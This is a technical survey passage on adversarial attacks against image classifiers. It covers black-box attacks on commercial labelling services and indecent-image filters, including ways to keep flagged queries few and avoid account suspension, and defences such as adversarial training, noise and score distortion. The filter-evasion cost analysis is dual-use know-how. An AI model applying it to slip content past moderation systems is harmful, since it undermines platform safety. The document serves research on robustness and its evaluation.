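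Training matters too. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known correct boundary. Adversarial examples existed almost everywhere, but requiring the altered picture to be one that the task could have produced cut errors by 90%. The remaining errors were mostly near the correct boundary, where people also find the pictures difficult. In this task, most adversarial examples therefore depended on how the network handled inputs unlike any in its training data. Training can't be the only cause, because *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) finds adversarial examples in networks with random weights.

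The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the geometric results as a warning, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible, and says they probably do not explain practical adversarial examples by themselves. The numbers support this, because existing networks fail at distances far below those at which the cube theorem makes failure unavoidable for realistic pictures. The theorem therefore allows for much more robust classifiers.

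### What people notice, and when the true label changes

Two changes of the same size can look very different. Brightening a whole 224 by 224 picture by 0.05 gives an L2 size of about 19 and is barely noticeable. Turning a black square of about 11 by 11 pixels white gives almost the same L2 size and is obvious. Shifting a pattern of fine black and white stripes by one stripe gives the largest possible L-infinity size, 1, yet the picture looks the same.

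Where the change occurs also matters. Shafahi and colleagues show a photograph of an ox that a classifier labels "traffic light" after an L-infinity attack. The perturbation is visible in the smooth sky. A sparse attack on the same photograph changes only a few pixels. It may change single pixels by much more, but the grass hides them.

People and classifiers can also fail on different pictures. Sutton and colleagues show a network that correctly labels an aeroplane under random noise so strong that a person can hardly make out the aeroplane. The same network mislabels a cat after a chosen change that leaves the cat plainly visible.

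A large enough perturbation may change the correct label itself. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sorts definitions of an adversarial example by what they compare the classifier's answer with, and the choice of definition matters when perturbations are large. Suppose an attacker turns a handwritten 1 into a 7 by adding a bar of seven white pixels. This change has an L2 size of √7 ≈ 2.6, not far above the limit of 2.0 at which Square Attack fooled the MNIST classifier.

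| Classifier's answer | Compared with the original's true label | Compared with the altered picture's true label | Compared with the classifier's earlier answer, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | error | correct | error |
| 1 | correct | error | correct |

Misclassification curves normally use the original image's true label. At large budgets, where an added bar can turn the original digit into a 7, they therefore count a classifier as wrong for recognising the 7 and as right for ignoring the bar.

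The data also limit how robust any classifier can be. If two pictures with different true labels are a distance D apart, the classifier can give the picture halfway between them only one label, which is wrong for at least one of the two. The minimum distance from that original picture to a misclassified one is therefore at most D/2.

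## Attacks on commercial services and the price of a query

Almost all the results so far come from classifiers that researchers ran on their own computers. Companies such as Google and Microsoft sell image recognition as an online service, where the customer sends a picture and gets back labels. An attacker learns less from each query to such a service, pays a small fee for it, and may lose the account.

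### How a service differs from a laboratory model

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, an image-labelling service, without a list of its possible labels. The service returned only the top labels, at most ten, and the number varied by picture. The scores seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. One picture scored 91% for "Dog" and 87% for "Dog Like Mammal", which add up to more than 100%.

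A picture with several correct labels has no single true class, so it has no margin in the usual sense. Researchers therefore have to define what counts as fooling the service, and their definitions differ.

The attacker also doesn't know how the service prepares a picture before classifying it, and this preparation can make the perturbation much smaller before it reaches the network. For example, if the service shrinks large pictures by averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels, a change of 51 brightness levels in one pixel becomes a change of about 13, while the same change to all four pixels remains 51.

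Services usually expect ordinary image files, which store brightness as whole numbers. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that many label-only attacks measure distances far more finely than these files allow and need substantial changes before they work on a real system.

Commercial services charge little per query. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 calls in 2019, and Clarifai charged $2.40 per 1,000 in 2018 for detecting indecent pictures. *From Head to Tail* (2025) gives a price of $1 or more per 1,000 calls for commercial face recognition. Providers also limit how often customers can call the service. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face allows 20 calls a minute on its free tier and, by default, 10 a second on paid tiers.

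Attacking one picture is fairly cheap and quick. Ten thousand queries cost $15 at Google's 2019 price and take about 17 minutes at ten a second. Measuring a whole misclassification curve with Square Attack could take 200 million queries for 1,000 pictures and 20 perturbation budgets, which would cost $300,000 and take more than seven months at the same speed. This helps explain why tests on commercial services use few pictures.

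### Google Cloud Vision, 2018 and 2019

The NES attack needs a score for the target class, but some services return scores only for their top labels, which may not include the target. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from an image of the target class. Their attack moves this image closer to the original image in small steps, keeps the target among the returned labels, and uses NES to raise the target's score between steps.

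They first measured how many more queries an attack on Inception v3 needs when the attacker has less information, using random target classes and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The last column shows what the median number of queries would cost at Google's 2019 price.

| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries | Price per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every class's probability | 99.2% | 11,550 | $17 |
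| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $74 |
| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $4,050 |

The label-only version of the attack makes many copies of the picture, adds slight random noise to each, and uses the share that keep the target label as a substitute score. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries, so $4,050 is now too high an estimate of what hiding the scores costs an attacker.

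The demonstration on Google's service used a picture of skiers, altered within an L-infinity budget of 0.1, twice the usual one. The service's top label for the altered picture was "Dog", but it also returned "Snow" with 84% and "Winter" with 67%, so it still labelled much of the scene correctly. This proves that a targeted attack was possible, but Ilyas and colleagues showed only this one picture and gave no success rate or query count for the service.

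Guo and colleagues tested SimBA on the same service with 50 random pictures. They counted an attack as successful if it removed the original picture's top three labels. Each step was meant to lower the highest score among those three labels. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the pictures within 5,000 calls, which cost at most $7.50 per picture. LFBA, the label-only baseline, succeeded on 25%.

LFBA starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it, so it also needed a size limit. Guo and colleagues counted an LFBA run as a success once the perturbation's L2 size was no larger than the largest in any successful SimBA run. This limit was generous. A gap of 45 points is too large to be due to chance, even with 50 pictures.

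However, removing the top three labels doesn't always remove every correct one. For one picture of camera equipment, the attack changed the top three from "Camera Accessory", "Product" and "Hardware" to "Weapon", "Gun" and "Firearm". "Optical Instrument", a correct label originally in fourth place, stayed on the list with 59%. The original list also included "Gun" with 61% and "Weapon" with 53%, so the classification was already uncertain before the attack.

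### Newer tests

Debenedetti and colleagues ran a larger test on an unnamed commercial detector of indecent pictures. They used 200 ImageNet pictures that another classifier had confidently labelled indecent. The detector rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a detection. RayS reached a median L-infinity perturbation of 32/255 with 225 queries, compared with 8/255 with 328 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50.

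The larger perturbation may reflect a limit of the attack rather than a more robust detector. When images use whole brightness levels, RayS can't detect an improvement of less than one level. Debenedetti and colleagues think this limit made the attack harder. If so, RayS stopped at a perturbation well above the minimum.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a new label-only attack on services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. It beat ADBA, the only attack used for comparison because calls were expensive, at every perturbation limit tested. The paper also tested the new attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and can serve as a classifier. With at most 50 queries per picture, the new attack's success rate was 32% higher than ADBA's. The CLIP test only simulated a label-only service, so it is weak evidence about paid multimodal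 models.

Two other tests relied on surrogate models. *S4ST* (2024) reports a targeted attack on services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu, with 500 altered pictures for each. The perturbations were made entirely with surrogates, without feedback from the services. They produced the target label or a close equivalent in 69.6% of cases with one surrogate and 91.7% with several. Unaltered pictures never produced the target label on Baidu's service, so the perturbations caused the target labels there. The attack in *DP-TRAE* (2025) starts with a surrogate's perturbation and then queries the target. It changed the top three categories for 92% of 50 pictures on Baidu's service. Many pictures got wrong labels before the attack had finished its queries, so the surrogate's perturbation probably explains much of the success.

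None of these tests reliably measures how much an image must change to fool a current service. They use different definitions of success, several have small samples, and a provider can replace its model at any time.

### When some answers cost more than others

A labelling service charges the same for every call, but a social network that filters indecent pictures doesn't treat all uploads alike. A harmless picture costs the user nothing. A picture that the filter flags may count as a violation, and repeated violations can lead to suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore split the cost of an attack into two parts:

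cost = (all queries) · c₀ + (flagged queries) · c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

Existing attacks do badly on this measure. The table shows the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a given median perturbation size on a ResNet-50. ImageNet has no forbidden content, so the original image's class stands in for the flagged class.

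| Attack | Perturbation size reached | Queries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2, 10 | 9,731 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | L2, 10 | 4,555 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | L2, 10 | 2,873 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | L2, 10 | 1,752 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | L-infinity, 8/255 | 3,591 | 50% |
| RayS | L-infinity, 8/255 | 328 | 74% |

About half of the queries in a binary search fall on the flagged side of the boundary. Attacks that use scores have an even larger share of their queries flagged, because they usually start from the original picture. SimBA stops as soon as the label changes, so a filter would flag every query except the last.

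An attacker can avoid most flagged queries by approaching the boundary from the unflagged side in small steps and stopping at the first flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only one egg. If the attacker can accept two flagged queries per search, they can take large steps until the first one and then small steps within the last interval.

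For a distance divided into 10,000 steps, the approximate average costs are as follows, with c₀ = 1:

| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cost if c_flagged = 10 | If 1,000 | If 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 14 | 7 | 84 | 7,014 | 70,014 |
| Large steps, then small | 100 | 2 | 120 | 2,100 | 20,100 |
| Small steps only | 5,000 | 1 | 5,010 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

Each search is the cheapest at one of the three prices, so there is no best attack without a price for flagged queries.

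The best way to estimate gradients also depends on how much more flagged queries count than others. Each single-query test in Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump yields one bit of information and has an even chance of being flagged, so these attacks gain about two bits per flagged query. OPT measures distances in small steps, which yields about 13 bits for a single flagged query. OPT's method wastes queries when all queries count equally, but it is better when only flagged ones matter.

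Using these ideas, Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries RayS makes by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4, but the attack then needed 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged queries. On the commercial detector, flagged queries fell from 172 to 79, while total queries rose from 225 to 311. If a platform restricted an account after seven violations, as Meta's published rules suggest, the attack would use up 12 accounts instead of 25.

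The trade is much worse for L2 perturbations. On ImageNet, the modified HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but increased unflagged ones from about 800 to more than a million. This helps the attacker only if one flagged query is as bad for them as roughly 3,300 unflagged ones. From the published rules of Facebook and X, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000 for an attack lasting a few days. They conclude that L2 attacks on real filters may not be worthwhile.

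### Attacks designed for a given price

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, object that a million unflagged queries aren't free. X allows 2,400 posts a day, and they assume it suspends an account after about ten violations. For an attack that lasts one day, a flagged query therefore counts as much as 240 unflagged ones, far below the 3,300 that the modified HopSkipJump would need.

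They set the cost of an unflagged query to 1 and of a flagged one to c*, and adapt two parts of existing attacks to these costs. When searching for the boundary, their method queries a point 1/(c* + 1) of the way from the unflagged end of the remaining interval to the flagged end. If the boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the query is flagged with probability 1/(c* + 1), so flagged and unflagged answers each contribute c*/(c* + 1) to the expected cost. With c* = 1 this is binary search, and with a very large c* it becomes the search by small steps. At c* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their method.

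The method estimates the direction of the boundary from samples scattered around a point slightly inside the unflagged region rather than on the boundary. Most samples are then unflagged, and the few flagged ones get more weight. If 90% are unflagged, each unflagged sample has a weight of 0.1 and each flagged one 0.9, so both groups have the same total weight. HopSkipJump's correction for uneven samples gives the same ratio of weights, so only the shifted centre is new.

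A preprint of the paper, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), gives median L2 distances for several values of c* at a fixed total cost. The table shows the results for one of the classifiers before and after both changes. SurFree, a label-only attack that estimates no gradient, uses only the new search.

| Attack | c* = 2, total cost 10,000 | c* = 100, total cost 150,000 | c* = 1,000, total cost 250,000 |
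|---|---|---|---|
| SurFree | 4.09 → 3.45 | 5.21 → 3.80 | 17.49 → 7.59 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 → 2.13 | 4.66 → 2.16 | 23.72 → 12.28 |
| GeoDA | 2.80 → 2.93 | 4.02 → 2.11 | 10.80 → 5.78 |
| CGBA | 1.21 → 1.15 | 2.22 → 1.58 | 9.97 → 6.23 |

Distances in different columns aren't comparable, because the total cost covers different numbers of queries. If half of the queries are flagged, it covers about 6,700 in the first column but about 500 in the last. The changes hardly matter when a flagged query costs twice as much as an unflagged one, and GeoDA does slightly worse with them. When a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much, they cut the distance by more than a third for every attack. An evaluator who ignores these costs would therefore expect much smaller perturbations than an attacker could achieve on a strict platform.

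Salmani and colleagues also beat the modified HopSkipJump on a ResNet-50 when only flagged queries were counted. Their method assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the image, and it needs a value for c*, which an outsider can only guess. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) raises the more basic objection that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. If the defender reacts that early, reducing 953 flagged queries to 610 makes no difference.

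### What average success rates leave out

In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 attacks that work without access to the target's internals. They sorted the attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how detailed the answers are, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data resembling the target's training data. Most real services return scores only for their top labels, but only one of the attacks, the NES version for partial score lists, was designed for such a service.

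Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to a classifier that reveals only the top label and its score. In targeted tests, the adapted attack clearly beat NES, but a label-only attack, which ignores the score, mostly did better still. An attacker who sees the score can always ignore it, so this result shows a weakness in current attacks, not that partial scores are useless.

They also criticise evaluations that report only an average success rate, sometimes with a query count, and not how success varies between pictures and tasks. SimBA's 70% success rate on Google's service could mean that the attack had a 70% chance of working on every kind of picture, or that it always worked on some kinds and never on others. An operator concerned about one kind, such as weapons, would need to know which is true, and a test on 50 mixed pictures can't show that. High averages in easy tests, such as untargeted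 attacks on undefended classifiers, are also little help in predicting which attack would do better in a hard one.

### What a surrogate adds

Suya and colleagues also found that some papers compare a new attack with attacks that use less information. ODS-RGF, for example, averaged 1,242 queries with surrogates, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack without them. To make the comparison fair, Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way. They first made adversarial pictures on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack only on those that failed to fool the target. This combination succeeded on every picture, with an average of 117 queries.

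That average combines two very different groups of pictures. If the pictures that still needed a search took the usual 2,317 queries each, they made up only about 5% of the total. The rest needed no search because attacks built on the surrogates already fooled the classifier.

A surrogate can also guide the search itself. *PriSM* (Ntais and Avgerinos, 2026) presents two ways to do this. One evolves a population of perturbations on the surrogate, then starts an evolutionary search on the target from that population. The other uses the surrogate to find the parts of the image that most affect the surrogate's prediction, and directs Square Attack's changes there. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, both needed 30 to 60% fewer queries than attacks without a surrogate. The guided Square Attack needed the fewest queries, but the evolutionary search had a higher success rate.

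If the same saving applied to the SimBA test, the $7.50 limit would fall to between $3.00 and $5.25. The saving matters more on a platform that penalises flagged pictures, because queries to the attacker's own surrogate are free and the operator cannot see them. An attacker who trained the surrogate on the target's answers would lose part of this advantage, because they would have to send the target pictures that the filter flags.

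A surrogate helps more when it closely resembles the target. Suya and colleagues note that success can drop sharply when the surrogate's training data don't overlap with the target's, and commercial services usually keep their training data secret. The high success rates in *S4ST* suggest that public models can still resemble commercial ones closely enough to be useful.

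## Defences that enlarge the change needed and defences that hinder the search

A defence can lower an attack's measured success rate at a given perturbation size in two ways. It can move the boundary between labels further from the images, so that fooling the classifier takes a larger change. Alternatively, it can leave the boundary where it is and make the classifier's answers less useful for finding it, in which case the minimum change needed stays the same.

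The difference between defences that enlarge the change needed and those that hinder the search is easy to miss in a table of results. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) ran Square Attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers with up to 2,500 queries per picture. The table converts the paper's accuracies to misclassification rates. The paper's own defence, AAA, alters the returned scores but almost never the label.

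| L2 budget | No defence | Adversarial training, L-infinity | Adversarial training, L2 | Noise on the input | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 13.0% | not reported | 9.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 21.0% | 14.4% | 33.8% | 7.4% |
| 1.0 | 97.8% | 33.2% | 23.7% | 40.9% | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 49.0% | 38.4% | 53.5% | 17.6% |
| 2.0 | 100.0% | 63.8% | 54.8% | 66.7% | 27.0% |
| 2.5 | 100.0% | 74.8% | 71.4% | 79.5% | 36.5% |

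AAA has the lowest curve by far, but it is a layer added to the undefended network and keeps that network's labels. At a budget of 0.5, Square Attack found perturbations that made the undefended network misclassify 81.3% of the pictures. Those altered pictures would get the same wrong labels with AAA in place. The true misclassification rate with AAA is therefore at least about 81% at this budget, more than ten times the measured 7.4%.

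### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training pictures small. Adversarial training looks for weights w that make the worst loss near each picture small:

minimise over w: average over (x, y) of max L(f_w(x′), y), with x′ no further than ε from x.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice, the trainer alternates between them:

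1. Take a batch of training pictures and run a white-box attack on each, within the budget ε.
2. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce this loss.
4. Attack the next batch from scratch, because the weights have changed.

The attack in step 1 needs several gradients per picture, so training takes several times as much computation as usual.

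A linear classifier shows why adversarial training moves the boundary. Suppose it adds up the elements of a picture, each with a weight of 1, and is right when the sum is positive. In a typical picture, one strong element contributes 0.3 towards the right answer and 100 weak elements contribute 0.02 each, so the sum is 2.3. An attacker who may change every element by e can lower the sum by 101e, so the label flips at e = 2.3/101 ≈ 0.023. A second classifier that uses only the strong element has a sum of 0.3, but the attacker can lower it only by e, so the label flips at e = 0.3. With a budget of 0.05, adversarial training would favour the second classifier, whose minimum distance is about 13 times as large.

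In this example, the second classifier gets some pictures wrong even without an attack. In these pictures, the strong element indicates the wrong class, and the classifier doesn't use the 100 weak elements that would have outweighed it.

Adversarial training also lowers real networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was 94.8% accurate on these pictures and the adversarially trained one 87.0%. On ImageNet, the corresponding accuracies for two versions of a WideResNet-50 were 77.1% and 66.3%.

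### How far adversarial training shifts the curve

On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's misclassification rate passes 80% at an L2 perturbation size of 0.5 or less. Neither adversarially trained network reaches that rate even at 2.5. In this L2 test, the network trained against L-infinity perturbations does only slightly worse at every budget than the one trained against L2 perturbations.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports a similar comparison of nine defended networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, or four brightness levels. The table shows some of these networks with two query-only attacks, Square Attack and SignFlip. SignFlip uses only the predicted label and randomly flips the signs of parts of the perturbation. AutoAttack, unlike these two, has access to the weights.

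| Network | Accuracy left on RobustBench | AutoAttack success | Square Attack success | SignFlip success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | not reported | not reported | 79.0% | 40% or less |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 25.3% | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.6% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 35.0% | 43.8% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| WideResNet-50, adversarial training | 38.1% | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
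| ConvNeXt-L, with extra augmentation and pretraining | 58.5% | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Swin-L, with extra augmentation and pretraining | 59.6% | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

Adversarial training cut Square Attack's success rate on a ResNet-50 from 79% to 16%. This drop largely reflects a real gain in robustness, because AutoAttack, which would be expected to succeed on nearly every picture against an ordinary network, succeeded on only 44%. But Square Attack missed well over half of the failures that AutoAttack found on the same network, and about two thirds on Swin-L. Adversarial training therefore makes successful perturbations less common and the remaining ones hard to find. An evaluator with only query access would wrongly attribute the whole drop to an increase in the smallest perturbation that causes misclassification.

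When Djilani and colleagues raised the budget to 16/255 and doubled the number of queries, Square Attack's success rate reached 79%, apparently against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. If so, it took about four times the perturbation to make the defended network fail as often as the ordinary one, even with the extra queries. Elsewhere, they name a different attack as the only one whose success rate rises by more than 30% at very large budgets, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

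The newest networks in the table halve Square Attack's success rate again. They combine adversarial training with heavy data augmentation, pretraining and weight averaging. Size matters less than these additions. Doubling the number of parameters made almost no difference, since smaller versions of ConvNeXt and Swin trained the same way had Square Attack success rates of 8.9% and 8.7%.

Djilani and colleagues argue that with very large networks and augmentation, robustness no longer has to reduce clean accuracy. Their figures are partly consistent with this. Swin-L's robust accuracy of 59.6% and the attack's success rate of 26.0% imply that the network classified roughly 80% of unaltered images correctly, compared with roughly 62% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. However, a fair comparison would need a Swin-L with the same pretraining but no adversarial training, which their experiments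 don't include.

Published robust networks also help attackers, who can use them as surrogates. The BASES attack combines several surrogates and uses queries to set the weight of each. It fooled Swin-L on 1.3% of pictures with ordinary surrogates and on 12.6% with adversarially trained ones, which is more than Square Attack achieved. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%.

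### Are these networks less confident when they are wrong?

Adversarially trained networks often have lower confidence, as Chen and colleagues mention. They measured an expected calibration error of 18.96% for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 91.47%. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of pictures, sorted by the confidence of the predicted label.

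Overconfidence alone can't produce an error this large. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so in an overconfident group it exceeds accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. Over all groups, overconfidence can add at most 100 − 91.47 = 8.53 points. Underconfident groups must account for at least the other 10.43 points. On average, the network's confidence was therefore at least 1.9 points below its accuracy.

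The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of 11.0%, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary one, but its accuracy was 87.0%, so it could have been either overconfident or underconfident. On ImageNet, adversarial training slightly reduced the calibration error of a WideResNet-50, from 5.4% to 5.0%.

None of this shows how confident the networks are in their wrong answers. A network that gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 91% of the time is underconfident overall, but it is just as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. Calibration on unaltered pictures is also weak evidence of calibration on altered ones. To find out, a researcher would have to measure confidence separately for right and wrong answers, before and after an attack.

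### Noise that hides small differences

Score-based attacks depend on comparing the margins of similar pictures, and random noise makes this comparison unreliable.

The simplest version adds noise to the logits. Suppose that each logit gets an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The margin is the difference between two logits, so its error has a standard deviation of √2. The attacker compares the margins of two queries, which raises it to √2 · √2 = 2. If the true margin fell by D, the comparison points the wrong way with probability

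Φ(−D/2),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For a change that lowers the margin by 4, this is 2%. For one that lowers it by 0.1, it is 48%, so the attacker might as well toss a coin. Averaging repeated answers would reduce the error, but slowly. To get from 48% to 2%, the attacker would need about 1,600 answers for each of the two pictures.

Qin and colleagues proposed in 2021 to add the noise to the picture instead. Let ν be the standard deviation of the noise on each element and ‖g‖ the length of the margin's gradient. Over short distances the noise shifts the margin by a random amount with standard deviation ν‖g‖, so the error in comparing two queries is √2·ν‖g‖. NES compares two pictures that lie σ on either side of the current one in a random direction, and the true difference between their margins is typically 2σ‖g‖. The length of the gradient cancels:

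true difference / noise = 2σ/(√2·ν) = √2·σ/ν.

If σ is 0.001, as in Ilyas and colleagues' work, and ν is 0.02, the ratio is 0.07 and the sign of the measured difference is right only about 52% of the time. If σ is 0.01, as in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the sign is right about 70% of the time.

The ratio depends on the attacker's step size but not on how steep the margin is, so flatter and steeper classifiers get the same protection. Square Attack changes whole blocks of pixels by up to twice the budget, which usually moves the margin much more than an NES step. This fits the results of *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which tested Square Attack with 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With an L2 budget of 1, input noise with a ν of 0.01 cut the attack's success rate from 87.8% to 24.9%. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, which allows an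 L2 size of up to 2.8, the same noise cut it only from 99.4% to 80.5%.

Input noise can also cause errors for ordinary users by pushing an image across a nearby decision boundary. In Chen and colleagues' tests, it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 91.1% and raised the calibration error from 3.5% to 6.3%. On ImageNet, the WideResNet-50 lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy and its calibration error rose from 5.4% to 5.8%. Other defences add noise to the network's intermediate features or multiply the logits by a random factor, as Dashtbani and colleagues do.

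### Scores that lead away from the boundary

Instead of blurring the scores, a defender can bend them. AAA makes the margin appear to grow as the attacker approaches the boundary. It divides the range of margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the direction inside each one. For a true margin m, the steps are:

1. Find the middle of the interval: a = (⌊m/τ⌋ + 1/2)·τ, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
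2. Set the visible margin to a − α·(m − a).

Chen and colleagues used τ = 6 and α = 1. For a true margin m between 0 and 6, the midpoint is 3 and the visible margin is 6 − m. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees the visible margin rise from 1 to 2 and rejects the change.

AAA is also designed to keep the confidence in the predicted label close to a value calibrated by temperature scaling. The two aims can conflict, so it adjusts the logits in up to 100 small steps to find a compromise. A second version, AAA-sine, replaces the sawtooth with a smooth wave, in which the visible margin falls in some places and rises in others.

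Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, instead alternates between two rules. Fu and colleagues also use intervals of length 6, and let t be the distance of the true margin above the start of its interval. One rule sets the visible margin to the start plus 1.8 + 0.7t, and the other sets it to the start plus 1.8 − 0.3t. The rules alternate in strips 0.12 wide. When an attack lowers the true margin within a strip, the visible margin falls under the first rule but rises under the second, which makes the attack's progress look like a setback.

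The table follows a picture towards the boundary. The confidences assume only two classes and, for AAA, ignore the adjustment for calibration.

| True margin | True confidence | Margin with AAA | Confidence with AAA | Margin with Dashed Line | Confidence with Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 3.9 | 0.98 |
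| 2 | 0.88 | 4.0 | 0.98 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 5.0 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 5.9 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

A confidence curve drawn from AAA's answers would rise as the perturbation grew and peak just before the label changed. With Dashed Line Defense, the picture furthest from the boundary has the lowest visible confidence in the table. An attacker who reaches the true margin of 5 sees 0.3, and every smaller positive margin shows a higher value, so an attack that accepts only improvements cannot progress unless a single step crosses the boundary. With either defence, the label changes at the same perturbation size as it would without the defence.

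Despite these distortions, AAA reduced calibration error on unaltered pictures, from 3.5% to 2.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 4.3% for the ImageNet WideResNet-50. This is partly because AAA moves the margin by at most 6. With two classes, lowering a margin from 12 to 6 takes the confidence from 0.99999 to 0.998, which a user would not notice. The scores change far more for pictures near the boundary, which make up a small part of an ordinary test set but almost all of an attack's later queries. A low calibration error on unaltered pictures therefore does not show that the scores remain accurate during an attack.

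Fu and colleagues give no calibration error for Dashed Line Defense. They note only that the visible margin differs from the true margin by at most τ. This guarantee is weak when τ is 6, because an image with a true margin of 5 can appear to have a margin near zero.

### Gradient confusion

AAA and Dashed Line Defense use only the scores. Gradient confusion, from October 2026, also uses the network's Jacobian, the table of slopes showing how each logit changes with each element of the picture. For every query, it computes the true gradient of the margin, then searches for a set of probabilities whose visible margin would have a gradient pointing as far away from the true one as possible. This works because the slope of a softmax probability depends on all the probabilities, so moving probability between classes changes how much each logit's slope contributes to the visible margin's gradient.

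To keep the answer usable, the top label must stay the same and the absolute changes to the probabilities should total at most 0.5. Solving this problem exactly is impractical, so the method assumes that the altered logits have the same slopes as the originals. On ImageNet it changes only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities directly. It adds about 15% to the time per query.

The next table compares success rates for Square Attack with 1,000 queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The last column gives the average total change to the probabilities, measured on 1,000 ImageNet pictures.

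| Defence | L2 budget 1 | L-infinity budget 0.05 | Average change to the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 99.4% | 0 |
| Noise on the input | 24.9% | 80.5% | 0.11 |
| Noise on the logits | 21.0% | 64.1% | 0.26 |
| Random logit scaling | 12.8% | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| AAA-sine | 9.8% | 43.4% | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion | 4.2% | 30.7% | 0.58 |

Gradient confusion gives the lowest attack success rates here, but not in every setting. On an ImageNet vision transformer with the L-infinity budget, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA-sine.

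It also distorts the scores most, with an average total change of 0.58. This means that about 0.29 of the probability moves from some classes to others, which could turn a confidence of 0.95 into 0.66. The average may exceed the stated limit of 0.5 because the method rescales the probabilities after solving for them and sometimes corrects the top label by hand. The paper describes the scores as still useful but doesn't report a calibration error.

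The explanation for its success is incomplete too. If the visible and true gradients are at an angle θ, a small step in a random direction changes the two margins in opposite directions with probability θ/180°. During ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the angle averaged between 25° and 28°. At 27°, the attacker would misjudge only 15% of small steps, and following the visible gradient would still lower the true margin at cos 27° ≈ 89% of the best rate. This effect seems too small to cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 31%. Square Attack's steps are also too large for this argument about gradients to apply, and the paper says that the angles don't establish the cause.

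With the L-infinity budget, successful attacks took 112 queries on average against the undefended network and 11 against the defended one. Most of the remaining successes therefore probably come from the random stripes and the first large squares. These can push an image across the decision boundary before the attacker has learned much from the scores, so a defence that only alters scores cannot prevent them.

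### What a label-only attack reveals

An attack that ignores the scores shows the boundary's position more clearly. Chen and colleagues ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on the undefended CIFAR-10 network with the same 2,500-query limit as Square Attack. Because AAA doesn't change the labels, RamBo would do about equally well against the defended network.

| L2 budget | Square Attack with AAA | RamBo, same labels |
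|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| 1.0 | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| 1.5 | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| 2.0 | 27.0% | 30.5% |
| 2.5 | 36.5% | 89.6% |

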